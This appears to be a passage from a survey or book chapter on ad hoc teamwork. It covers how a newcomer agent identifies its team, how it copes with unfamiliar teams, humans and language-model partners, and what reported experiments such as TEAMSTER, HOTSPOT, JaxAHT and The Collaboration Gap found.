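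A designer can also save computation by planning over beliefs only at the points where a wrong choice is hard to undo. For the two doors, the designer would only need to add one rule to the stored policies, under which the agent waits unless one door has at least a 90% chance.

### When the agent knows enough

A newcomer can stop trying to identify its team once further evidence would not change what it does. If ten possible teams would all go through the left door, the newcomer does not need to know which one it has joined. This may be why doubt about the team slowed RecBayes less than doubt about the task.

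The newcomer should therefore add up the probabilities of all the teams that call for the same response, rather than just follow the most likely team. Suppose it gives team A a 40% chance and teams B and C 30% each. A goes right, B and C go left, and the newcomer earns 10 points for going the same way as its team and none otherwise. Following the most likely team means going right, which earns 4 points on average, while going left earns 6.

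Fern and colleagues proved a much stronger result for cases where the person accepts any help that suits the goal and can ignore the rest without harm. The helper starts by treating all goals as equally likely and always offers the action that suits the most goals it has not yet ruled out. Each rejected offer eliminates at least half of the remaining goals. With eight goals, the person rejects at most three offers, and with 1,000 goals at most nine, however long the task lasts. The helper may finish the task without learning the exact goal.

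In an experiment with computer folders, a program helped more when it learned from rejected offers. Fern and colleagues used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, among 226 folders, and simulated a user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the path to the right folder. The user needed 1.32 clicks on average when the program suggested folders only once, and 1.23 when it revised its suggestions after each click.

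### When a wrong guess is worse than doing nothing

In the first game, the player lost nothing if the helper opened the wrong door, so the helper had no reason to hold back. In the kitchen, a wrongly poured ingredient would have spoiled the dish, and Fern and colleagues did not let the helper pour.

A newcomer that can do harm needs to be surer before it acts. Suppose that going to the wrong door now blocks the team's way and loses 20 points, and that there is no time to wait for more evidence. At even odds, a guess averages −5 points, while doing nothing scores zero. The newcomer should go to a door only if it believes that door has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. At 70%, going to the likelier door averages 1 point. An agent that mixes its policies would still go to the other door three times in ten, and would average −2.6 points.

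Doing nothing can also be risky. If a team needs four members to finish and the newcomer is the fourth, standing still guarantees failure, so even a poor guess may be worth acting on.

### Testing policies before they join the team

Ad hoc agents usually try to maximise the team's average return, but a high average can hide behaviour the designer wants to avoid. A delivery robot might raise the average by moving faster and crashing occasionally. Zorzi and colleagues adapted Seldonian optimisation, in which the designer specifies an unwanted behaviour and a level of confidence. The algorithm then either returns a policy that passes a statistical test or reports that it has found none.

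Their algorithm works from records and needs no further contact with the team. The designer supplies:

- recorded games with that team, including every agent's actions and the exact probabilities with which the ad hoc agent chose its own
- a set of candidate policies for the agent
- a list of policies that each teammate might be following
- a measure of the behaviour to control, with a minimum acceptable average.

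The algorithm uses part of the records to estimate how the environment works and to pick the most likely policy for each teammate. From these it predicts how each candidate would behave. It then corrects the predictions with the rest of the records, giving more weight to games in which the agent did what the candidate would have done. The weights alone would be very unreliable. If a candidate is 1.8 times as likely as the recorded policy to take each of 25 recorded actions, that single game gets a weight of about 2.4 million.

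Finally, the algorithm calculates a lower limit for each candidate's true average, discards every candidate whose limit is too low, and selects the one with the highest estimated return from the rest. With four candidates and an overall error rate of 5%, it tests each candidate at an error rate of 1.25%, so that testing several does not make a false pass more likely.

The guarantee holds even when the agent's guess about a teammate is wrong. A wrong guess makes the corrected estimates noisier, so the algorithm needs more data before any candidate passes, but the estimates are still right on average because the designer knows how the agent chose its actions in the records. The guarantee does require the teammates to behave as they did in the records, whatever policy the newcomer uses. It also covers only the average, so a policy that passes can still behave badly in a particular game.

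Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three games, comparing it with a method that chose the candidate policy with the highest estimated return. In a game where three agents had to keep choosing the same action, this simpler method picked a policy with too little agreement 10% to 25% of the time, and the new algorithm never did. In a two-player version of blackjack, which also required agreement, the algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded games before it began to output policies.

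The third game was level-based foraging, with two agents and two food items, and the behaviour to control was the return itself. With 10,000 recorded games, the algorithm produced a policy about 75% of the time and never chose a bad one. But the simple method also stopped choosing bad policies once it had 5,000 games. By the time the algorithm had enough data to answer regularly, its choices were no safer than the simple method's, though it did provide a guarantee.

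These foraging figures come from a version based on Student's t-test. This version assumes that the averages follow a bell curve and has no strict guarantee for a limited number of games. In blackjack, it occasionally chose a bad policy when it had little data. The version with the strict guarantee never did, but it needed more games.

The algorithm also identifies the teammates once, from the records, and does not update its choice during play. A company could use the algorithm to check a robot before adding it to a warehouse where the company has already recorded the other robots. A newcomer that finds out which team it has joined only when it arrives would need tested policies for every possible team and a way to choose among them.

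### Whether the team's goal is the agent's goal

So far the newcomer has always wanted what the team wants. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) drop this assumption. They give the example of two friends who should share a ride if they have the same destination, but not if they are going in opposite directions. In their account, a goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can either reach it alone or find a teammate who also wants it.

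In their first test, two agents move around a grid. Each corner gives 1 point to agents that want it, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives 0.2 points to an agent that goes there alone. An agent that reaches any of these squares cannot move again, so it has to decide beforehand whether to cooperate. It should choose a corner it wants only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its teammate will go there too. The second test is a version of level-based foraging in which each agent wants only some of three kinds of fruit, and some fruit takes two agents to collect. In both tests, the agent sees a noisy signal of what its teammate wants.

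Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from reaching it. Agents that want different fruit still walk to an apple in the same way, so a GRILL agent learns how to reach each goal by imitating recordings of other agents. It then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue with which teammate, so whether it helps depends on its own rewards.

Each method was trained 20 times, and every trained agent was tested in 1,000 games for each degree of overlap between the two agents' goals. In the first test, all methods did about equally well when the agents shared at least one goal. When they shared none, agents trained with every method sometimes went to a corner and waited for a partner that did not come. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chose the correct square less than 30% of the time. In foraging, GRILL earned more than all three rival methods, and over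 90% of the goals it attempted were worth pursuing. It still cooperated too little, passing up shared goals slightly more often than its rivals did.

A second version of GRILL also learns to predict its teammate's actions. In foraging, this raised GRILL's average reward by 5.5% when the signal of the teammate's goals was fairly clear, by 95% when the signal was very noisy, and by 143% when there was no signal. Predicting a teammate's actions is therefore most useful when the teammate's behaviour is the main evidence of its goals.

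These tests score the agent by its own reward, so they measure whether it has learned when cooperating increases that reward. They do not measure whether it should help a team whose goal is harmful, or one that cheats to reach a legitimate goal. An agent that maximises the team's return will help in both cases, and the better it recognises what the team is doing, the more effective its help will be. A designer who wants it to refuse has to specify that separately, in the agent's own rewards or through limits like those Zorzi and colleagues test for.

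## When the team is not one the agent knows

The newcomer at the heavy door became confident in the wrong team because its library did not contain the right one. Suppose a team goes left 30% of the time and right otherwise, and the newcomer's library holds two models, one of a team that goes left 90% of the time and one of a team that does so 60% of the time. In ten typical steps, the actual team goes left three times and right seven times. The 60% model gives that sequence a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4⁷. The 90% model gives it 0.9³ × 0.1⁷, which is about 4,900 times smaller. A newcomer that began with even odds is now more than 99.9% sure that it has joined the 60% team, and after ten more typical steps the odds reach about 24 million to 1.

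Both stored models are wrong, so the newcomer will prepare for a team that usually goes left when this one usually goes right. Bayes' rule has led it to the stored model that predicts the team least badly. In the ATPO experiments, a probability of 90% for one combination of team and task was good evidence that the newcomer had identified it, but only because the researchers had included the right combination in the library.

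### Noticing that no model fits

The newcomer could discover the problem by checking how well the 60% model predicts, rather than whether it predicts better than its rival. One measure is the average log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed move, averaged over all moves. Here the 60% model scores

0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.4 = −0.795.

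If the team really went left 60% of the time, the model's expected score would be

0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673.

This gap eventually reveals that the team is not one the newcomer knows, but it does so slowly. A team that really went left 60% of the time would have about a one in 18 chance of going left three times or fewer in ten steps, so a careful newcomer could not yet reject that model. The chance of six or fewer moves to the left in twenty steps is about one in 150. The newcomer therefore puts odds of thousands to one on the 60% team before it has good reason to doubt it. If the actual team went left half the time, the gap would take about a hundred steps to reach two standard errors, but the delay would usually do less harm because a nearly correct model tends to lead to nearly the right choices.

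The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) also notes that a Bayesian belief ranks models against one another but cannot establish that any of them is correct. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) uses the term "model criticism" for asking whether a given model could have produced the observed actions, as opposed to choosing the best of several models. Some agents in the survey compare the action frequencies a model predicts with those in a recent stretch of play. This is harder when the model's action probabilities change at every step depending on what has happened so far. In the 2019 paper, the agent therefore learns during the interaction how the model's scores would be distributed if the model were correct, and rejects the model if its actual score is too unusual.

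Their test can combine several scores, because a single score can miss some kinds of error. Suppose a stored model gives left and right equal chances, but the team always goes left. Every move then has a log-likelihood of −0.693, exactly what the model predicts, so the average log-likelihood never reveals the error. Counting the moves to the left would reveal it within a few steps.

### Adding a team to the library

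Rejecting every stored model helps only if the agent has something else to try. PLASTIC-Policy can learn a policy for the new team by trial and error, but it has to start from scratch because its stored policies mix the team's habits with how the environment works.

Ribeiro developed TEAMSTER to keep the two apart. It has a separate model of each team but only one model of the environment, which it goes on improving whichever team it is with. It has to see the full state, its teammates' actions and the rewards. Whenever it joins a team, it adds a blank team model to its library and gives all the models equal probability. It then repeats four steps:

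1. It picks the most probable team model, which may be the blank one.
2. It plans its action with UCT, using the team model to predict its teammates and the environment model to predict the results.
3. It acts, and sees what its teammates did, the new state and the reward.
4. It updates its belief with PLASTIC's rule and trains the environment model and the blank team model on what it saw.

Afterwards, the model that started out blank joins the library as a known team.

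The blank model lets the newcomer detect a new team with the same method it uses to recognise known ones. Suppose the newcomer in the example also has a blank model, which has learned nothing yet and gives left and right equal chances. After the same ten steps, Bayes' rule favours the blank model over the 60% model by 2.8 to 1. In a larger team, the blank model starts at a disadvantage. Three teammates with four moves each have 64 combined actions, and the blank model gives each combination a probability of about 1/64. A stored model that predicts one teammate perfectly and guesses about the other two gives the observed combination a probability of 1/16. The newcomer may therefore keep favouring the wrong stored model until the blank model has learned a good deal.

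Ribeiro tested TEAMSTER in pursuit on a five-by-five grid and on maps of three buildings that agents had to leave as quickly as possible. Each environment had three hand-written teams. The agent practised with one team at a time, for 5,000 steps in pursuit, and Ribeiro measured its score with all three teams before it moved on to the next. The table shows scores with the other two teams after the agent had practised only with the first. PLASTIC-Model had both an exact model of the environment and the first team's actual program.

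| Unfamiliar team | Random agent | PLASTIC-Policy | TEAMSTER | PLASTIC-Model | Original member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, second team | 56.9 | 82.1 | 91.5 | 84.3 | 94.3 |
| Pursuit, third team | 45.7 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 94.1 |
| NTU map, second team | 69.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| NTU map, third team | 69.1 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| ISR map, second team | 69.2 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
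| ISR map, third team | 64.0 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| Pentagon map, second team | 61.9 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
| Pentagon map, third team | 80.8 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 |

On the NTU map, every agent that had practised with one team did about as well with each of the other teams as that team's original member, so identifying the team would hardly have helped. Elsewhere, TEAMSTER scored higher than PLASTIC-Policy with five of the six unfamiliar teams. TEAMSTER's average with the second ISR team was poor, but its scores there had a standard deviation of 31 points, which suggests that a few trials went very badly.

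With the second pursuit team, PLASTIC-Model scored 84.3 using exact models of the environment and the first team. TEAMSTER, which had learned everything from experience, scored 91.5. Ribeiro also tested two hybrids. The one with an exact environment model and a learned team model scored 90.7, and the one with a learned environment model and the exact team program scored 81.8. The two agents that had the exact program of the wrong team therefore did worst. Ribeiro's explanation is that a hand-written program predicts with complete certainty, which misdirects the planner when the team is a different one, while a learned model's predictions are less certain. The effect was much weaker on the Pentagon map and did not appear on the ISR map.

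Once the agents had practised with all three teams, TEAMSTER scored 91 to 95 in pursuit, well ahead of PLASTIC-Policy's 77 to 86. On the Pentagon map, TEAMSTER scored 83 to 88, behind PLASTIC-Policy's 89 to 91. With the first Pentagon team, the two agents that had learned the environment scored about 84, and the two that had an exact model of it scored about 91. Sharing one environment model across teams saves the agent from relearning the walls, but a faulty model may make the agent less helpful to every team. Ribeiro concludes that TEAMSTER is the more reliable algorithm, which fits the pursuit results better than the Pentagon ones.

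In another test, Ribeiro put the agents in a pursuit team with one predator of each behaviour, so each teammate was familiar but the combination was new. TEAMSTER models each predator separately but stores and selects whole teams, so it could not directly combine what it had already learned. It seemed to do better than PLASTIC-Policy for the first 3,000 steps. PLASTIC-Policy then caught up, and by 15,000 steps all the agents did equally well. If Ribeiro scored these hunts as in the later ATPO tests, a good hunt took about eight steps, so 3,000 steps could cover hundreds of hunts. Neither agent learns fast enough to adapt to a new team in a single meeting.

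AATEAM, a 2020 method by Chen and others, combines what the agent knows about several teams. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, when the agent faces an unknown team, AATEAM weighs the characteristics of known teams using attention, a mechanism a neural network uses to calculate how much weight to give each item. Like TEAMSTER, it requires access to the full state and the teammates' actions. Blending known teams should work best when the new team falls somewhere between them. It would fail in the earlier example, because no weighted average of 90% and 60% is 30%.

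### Teams that change size

A team may also become unfamiliar because somebody joins or leaves. With the four pursuit behaviours and one to five teammates, there are 125 possible teams, and the team may change in the middle of a task. What the agent has learned about the old team can then mislead it about the new one.

In graph-based policy learning, the approach behind Rahman and colleagues' PO-GPL, the agent keeps a description of each teammate rather than a list of whole teams. It estimates the value of a combined action by adding contributions from individual agents and from pairs. When a teammate leaves, its terms drop out of the sum, and the agent can keep using the same networks. However, this sum cannot exactly represent the value of an action that needs three agents, such as opening a door that moves only when all three push.

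A designer may also control several newcomers at once. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a warehouse where two companies' robots have to lift a box together. They also use a small game to show why copying one good ad hoc agent is not enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Players outside the designer's control choose 1 a third of the time.

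An ad hoc agent playing with two such players wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does. If it chooses 1, both others must choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3. If it chooses 0, exactly one of the others must choose 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3. Every policy is therefore a best response, so practice gives the agent no reason to prefer one. If the designer controls two of the three players, and both follow the same policy and choose independently, they still win at most 4/9 of the time. They do better if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, a division of roles that perfect recognition of the third player would not have produced. They then win whenever the third player chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

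Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, trains the newcomers together and has each one build a summary of its teammates from what it has seen and done. In predator-prey and in battles from the computer game StarCraft II, this summary improved performance with teams not seen in training. However, the same five learning algorithms produced both the training teams and the new ones, so the tests did not include unfamiliar kinds of team.

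### Practising with many kinds of partner

A designer who cannot predict an agent's partners can train it with a varied set, in the hope that any real partner will resemble one of them. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains several teams separately and keeps copies from different stages of training, so that the partners range from unskilled to skilled. BRDiv is designed to produce partners that need different kinds of help, by rewarding each partner for scoring well with its own best response and badly with the best responses to the others.

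Partners can exploit that second reward by ruining the game whenever they meet a stranger, which teaches the newcomer nothing useful. CoMeDi discourages this sabotage by also placing partners in situations where two ways of working are mixed up, and rewarding them for cooperating there. ROTATE alternates between training the newcomer and generating partners with whom the newcomer falls furthest short of a best response. If a best response would earn 10 points with some partner and the newcomer earns 4, the gap is 6. If nobody can score with a partner, there is no gap, so generating that partner does not serve ROTATE's objective.

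The 2026 *JaxAHT* study compares these methods and several others on two foraging grids, two kitchens from Overcooked and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It tested up to 140 settings for each method on each task. Methods that generated their own partners then trained for 195 million steps, or 390 million in the harder kitchen. The test partners included hand-written programs, agents trained by reinforcement learning and, for some tasks, policies based on records of human play.

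No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. FCP did surprisingly well, given that it is simple and its limitations had motivated several of the other methods. The developers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less strictly. The test partners may also have favoured some methods, because some partners came from CoMeDi and others from IPPO, the algorithm that trains FCP's partners. Part of the test therefore again used new partners of a familiar kind.

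The study also compares a plain learning agent with a memory to two agents that build an explicit summary of their teammate. The summaries helped in the kitchens, where partners take on different roles, but made no difference in foraging, and in Hanabi the plain agent did much better. The developers suggest that an agent with a memory already learns to track its teammate when the task requires it, and that the extra training goal can then hurt performance. Explicit recognition may therefore be unnecessary for some tasks, even with new partners.

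### Partners of an unfamiliar kind

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with partners of a different kind from those in training. The agents adapt "in context", which means that a neural network takes the record of recent play as input and can change its behaviour without further training. They played a version of Overcooked in which each agent sees only a five-by-five area, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong dishes lose points.

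The agents learned from recordings of other agents practising with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed four families of hand-written rules, ranging from one that contributes very little to one that can cook and deliver alone. The two kinds of partner typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations they faced.

The two main methods are Algorithm Distillation, which imitates the whole course of another agent's learning, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts what an expert would do given the record so far. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation scored 8.1 on average and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. In new kitchens, both scored lower than the random agent, with 2.6 for Algorithm Distillation and 6.9 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer against 8.0.

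One wide kitchen accounts for much of the poor result in familiar kitchens. There the two methods averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while the random agent scored 0, so both were getting in their partners' way. In each of the other five familiar kitchens, both did at least as well as the random agent, though often because of their partner. In four of those kitchens, both methods scored 40 with the self-sufficient partners and 0 with the two least capable families of partners. The random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the self-sufficient partners.

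Changes in score over time are better evidence than these averages of whether the agents recognise their partner. A newcomer that was learning about its partner should do better in later games, but scores barely rose over 100 games with the same partner. Showing the agents their partner's actions raised Algorithm Distillation's average from 8.1 to 9.0 in familiar kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Longer records and larger networks made little difference. With new partners trained by reinforcement learning, the agents did moderately better but still hardly improved as they played, so the unfamiliar kind of partner explains only part of the failure.

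Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to infer the partner's policy. This is convincing where the partner needed help, but with a self-sufficient partner, an agent that scores 40 from the first game may have no room to improve. The main comparison is also with a random agent rather than a best response, so it does not show how much a newcomer could have scored by recognising each partner.

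### What a partner can do

A newcomer can also do without a library of partners if it treats each partner as a set of separate abilities. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, list what a partner can and cannot do, such as chopping vegetables or carrying plates. Ten such abilities can describe 1,024 different partners, and what the agent learns in one task carries over to the next.

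After each task, the agent draws 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities at random and works out how the pair would have done the task if each list were correct. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It then concludes that the partner has an ability if most of the lists it has kept so far include it. The agent knows the goal, and the partner can correct its actions. Most agents joining an unfamiliar team can't count on this much help.

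In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the agent's list of its partner's abilities was almost entirely correct within five tasks. The partner corrected about three-quarters of the agent's actions at first, but this share fell to under 30% with a fairly capable partner and under 5% with a less capable one. In a kitchen game with simulated partners, the agent was still wrong about 18% to 20% of the abilities after five tasks. It gave its partner fewer jobs the partner could not do, but the share of its actions that were corrected hardly changed with two of the three kinds of partner. Many plans worked equally well in the kitchen, so knowing its partner's abilities was not enough for the agent to predict what the partner would do.

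Tisnikar and colleagues then applied the method to 225 recorded games by 15 people, who played with some of their abilities switched off. People with the same restrictions used different strategies, and the agent's single plan rarely matched their play. The agent misjudged 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities for the three sets of restrictions. A second version compared each game with up to 50 plans for every list and kept the list if any plan was close to the game. This reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%.

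The improvement looks smaller when compared with simply assuming that a partner can do everything. That assumption would have been wrong for 30% of abilities under the first and third sets of restrictions, which each removed three of the ten. The first set prevented players from handling any of the three vegetables, and the third prevented them from handling either plate or delivering dishes.

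## Teams of people and of language model agents

Tisnikar and colleagues used recorded games from 15 people, who therefore could not react to the agent. In a live team, a person sees what the newcomer does, may change plans because of it, and can answer a question. Agents built on language models, programs that read and write ordinary text, can do the same. Most methods for recognising a known team assume that teammates don't do these things.

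### A robot helps to clear toxic waste

In *HOTSPOT*, Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues (2024) ran an ad hoc agent on a robot that worked with people. They divided a laboratory room into five areas, including the door and two workbenches, and placed coloured balls in three of them to represent toxic waste. The person could pick up a ball but then had to stand still until the robot arrived with its container. The two possible tasks were two layouts of the balls, and only the person knew which one was in use.

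The robot had access to its own position, and a sensor signalled when a ball landed in the container. It could not observe the person or the balls, but it could use a turn to ask where the person was.

Its decision module has a model of each task and infers the task and the state together, much as ATPO does. The models assume that the person knows the layout, sees everything and usually makes the best move, but sometimes pauses or takes a wrong turn. At each step, the team loses 1 point for every ball on the floor and 2 for every ball in the person's hands, so keeping the person waiting lowers the team's score.

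Unlike ATPO, the module plans to gather information. For each task m, it gives every action two values in each state x: Q for getting the job done and I for finding out more. It then picks the action a with the highest

Σ p(m) × b(x) × [(1 − H) × Q_m(x, a) + H × I_m(x, a)], where the sum runs over all tasks and states.

Here p(m) and b(x) are the robot's beliefs about the task and the state. H is its uncertainty about the state, from 0 when it is sure to 1 when all states are equally likely. The more uncertain the robot is, the more it favours actions that give it information, such as asking a question, over actions that advance the task. H does not directly measure uncertainty about the task, but the answers help reduce that too, because people go where the balls are.

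The speech module turns each answer into a location in three stages. An online service transcribes the speech, one program looks for a place name in the text, and another matches that name to one of the five areas. Before the trials, Ribeiro and colleagues had four speakers read out 257 phrases to measure how often the module confused one area with another. The decision module uses these error rates, adjusted so that none is zero, which prevents a misheard word from ruling out the true task.

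In the live trials, the transcript was right 58.6% of the time. Among phrases that contained enough information to locate the person, the second stage found the right name in 77.8% and the third gave the right area in 74.1%. These figures can be higher than the first because a transcript with a mistake may still contain the word needed to locate the person, such as "door". The three percentages could have come from a very small sample, with 17 of 29 phrases correct at the first stage, 21 of 27 at the second and 20 of 27 at the third. If those were the counts, the true rate for the last stage could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 87%.

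Even at 74% accuracy, an answer is strong evidence. If the errors were spread evenly over the other four areas, one answer would favour the right area over any other by about 11 to 1. In simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a robot that could not ask. When the robot knew the layout, being unable to ask made no significant difference, because it could drive to a ball and wait for the person. When it had to work out the layout, it took significantly longer, because it could learn about the person only from balls landing in its container, which happened at most three times per task.

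### What nine live trials can show

Seven members of the laboratory took part, and two of them did a second trial with the other layout. The person and the robot finished the task in all nine trials. On average, the robot identified the layout in fewer steps than a simulated agent with full information needed to finish the task. Ribeiro's thesis plots the robot's uncertainty about the layout over about 18 steps. The uncertainty fell from 1 bit, or even odds, to about 0.2 bits, equivalent to 97% belief in one layout.

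Ribeiro and colleagues compared these results with those of simulated agents, each run for 32 trials. Their algorithm took significantly more steps than a planner that could observe everything, but not significantly more than one that was given the layout and had the same limited view as the algorithm.

The live trials show that the decision and speech modules can work together on a real robot, but there were too few to show that failures are rare. A robot that failed one trial in four would still have about one chance in 13 of finishing all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues also conclude that the simulated person was realistic, because live and simulated trials did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, since with nine live trials and 32 simulated ones, a test would reliably detect only a difference at least about as large as the usual spread between trials.

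The setting was also easy in several ways. There were only two layouts, so a guess would be right half the time. The participants had just learned the rules from one of the researchers. They also took turns with the robot, which Ribeiro and colleagues name as the main limitation. No live trial used a robot that acted at random or already knew the layout, so all the comparisons depend on the simulation.

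A simulated pursuit game was a slightly harder test, with 626 states instead of 260. The algorithm took 12.84 steps on average. An agent that knew the task and had the same limited view took 10.22, a planner that saw everything took 6.75, and an agent that acted at random took 76.06. The difference between 12.84 and 10.22 was not significant, but a real delay of that size could easily go undetected in 32 trials.

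None of these tests shows whether a robot can recognise how a particular person works, because the library held two tasks but only one model of human behaviour, which the robot used for all seven people.

### Why people strain the idea of a known team

A library would need several models of people, and it is unclear how many, since even Tisnikar and colleagues' players with identical restrictions played differently. Teams of people and machines also vary. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers and sorts the teams into five types by features such as who leads, whether members can swap roles and how long the team exists. In one study, a person and a program check faces at a building's entrance, while in another, two people and a program take aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one type of team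 apply to another, so a robot's success with seven people in one room is little evidence that it would succeed with people in general.

One person's behaviour also changes from day to day. The HOTSPOT model allows for this by giving each move a chance of being a lapse, but it treats lapses as independent, whereas somebody who has misremembered the layout will repeat the same mistake. If the model gives each lapse a 10% chance, four in a row have a probability of one in 10,000 under the true task, and the robot may become confident in the wrong task.

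People also adapt to the newcomer, which breaks the assumption that the team's policy is fixed. For example, if the robot heads for the wrong workbench, the person may walk over to fetch the robot. If the robot then asks where the person is, the answer will seem to confirm that it chose the right workbench. Adaptation can also help, since a person who notices that the robot is lost may explain what to do.

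The person in the laboratory could have told the robot the layout at the start. The robot could ask only about the person's location, not the layout, so it had to infer the task partly because of how the experiment was designed. A robot in a home would still need to infer the task when the person is busy, does not answer or assumes that the job is obvious. A sensible newcomer would ask when an answer is likely and useful, and watch the rest of the time.

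### Predicting the next job

A newcomer that knows the current task can help more by anticipating the next one. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested this in a simulated home. Their agent knows the person's current task, such as preparing breakfast, and uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict the person's likely next tasks. A separate program checks the predictions against known facts and past routines, removes impossible tasks and corrects the order. A logical planner then works out actions for the current task and the next one together. For example, when the agent goes to the bedroom for a board game, it can pick up wine for the guests on the way.

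The agent also predicts the person's individual actions, using small decision trees learned from 1,000 examples, so that the two don't both go for the same object. Over 100 daily routines, the average number of steps was:

| Version of the agent | Steps |
|---|---|
| Predicts both tasks and actions | 26.8 |
| Predicts tasks only | 29.3 |
| Predicts actions only | 34.1 |
| Predicts neither | 37.5 |
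| Language model chooses every action | 39.7 |

Knowing the person's likely next task helped the team more than knowing their next move. The language model was useful for guessing the next task, such as what people do after breakfast, but poor at choosing individual actions, even with up to three corrections per trial. In a separate test on 20 routines, the team took 33.1 steps when the agent used a plain prompt without checks, and 28.9 when it added a program to check the model's guesses.

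In these tests, another logic program simulated the person, and it did not reason about the agent. The results therefore show that common-sense guesses about household routines are useful, but they don't show whether the agent could cope with somebody who changes plans in response to its actions.

### A language model in place of Bayes' rule

Language models can also recognise a known kind of teammate, which is the central task in this field. According to Dodampegama and Sridharan, earlier work tried language models as ad hoc teammates in the hidden-role game Avalon in 2023 and in planning for mixed teams in 2024. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) gives a language model a library of five kinds of cook in Overcooked, each with a stored best-response policy. The agent watches its partner for a fixed period, then describes the partner's behaviour in words, including how long it stood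 near the plates. The language model compares this description with the typical figures for each kind and picks one, and the agent switches to the matching policy. In a second version, the language model also receives the five most similar past records, each labelled with the correct kind.

For each of three kitchens, the table gives the share of partners identified correctly, then the average return. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that adds up the same kind of evidence with fixed weights.

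| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| Language model with past records | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Knows the partner's kind | 188 | 272 | 188 |

Given past records, the language model recognised partners more accurately than PLASTIC in every kitchen but did not help them more. It averaged 150 points across the three kitchens, compared with 151 for PLASTIC and 157 for logistic regression. An agent that knew its partner's kind averaged 216. Even 96% accuracy left scores well below that, probably because the agent has to watch for a while before it can choose a policy. The language model therefore adds little when somebody has already summarised the partner's behaviour in a few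 figures.

A language model agent may also fail to act on a correct belief. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that such agents often carry on with a plan after their partner has taken over the same job, even when they have correctly recognised the change. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to track what its partner is doing and a language model to plan. When the partner does something the agent considered very unlikely, the agent stops and plans again. Agents with simpler rules for when to replan earned similar rewards in some cases, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as this agent.

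### When the newcomer can talk

A newcomer that can read instructions and ask questions may not have to infer the task from a list of possibilities, but it and its teammates still have to understand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* tests this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each receive a map with about half the cells hidden, so that together they have the whole maze. They have to agree on every move, and nobody tells them how to describe the map. The score is the share of the shortest route they complete.

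The experiment covered 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier. About half of them solved the mazes almost perfectly when working alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when the same information came as two half-maps. Nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves than they had alone. In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The pair did not notice the mismatch at first because the maze's start, (1,1), and end, (5,5), are the same in either order.

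Speaking order clearly affected the agents' scores. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. o3 proposed a full coordinate system when it spoke first, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. This is a problem for an ad hoc agent because a team already at work usually has an established way of communicating.

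*The Collaboration Gap* also tests an agent joining midway. Two weak agents talked for two to eight turns, and then o3 replaced one of them. The longer the weak pair had been talking, the less o3 improved the result. o3 helped much more when it wrote only the opening message and two weak agents continued from there.

Agents that cannot talk freely may misread each other's signals. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the second player see the animal. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "light on" usually means a cat, while GPT-5.2 called it natural for the light to mean a dog. If partners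 disagree half the time, signalling earns nothing on average and removing the wall earns 5.

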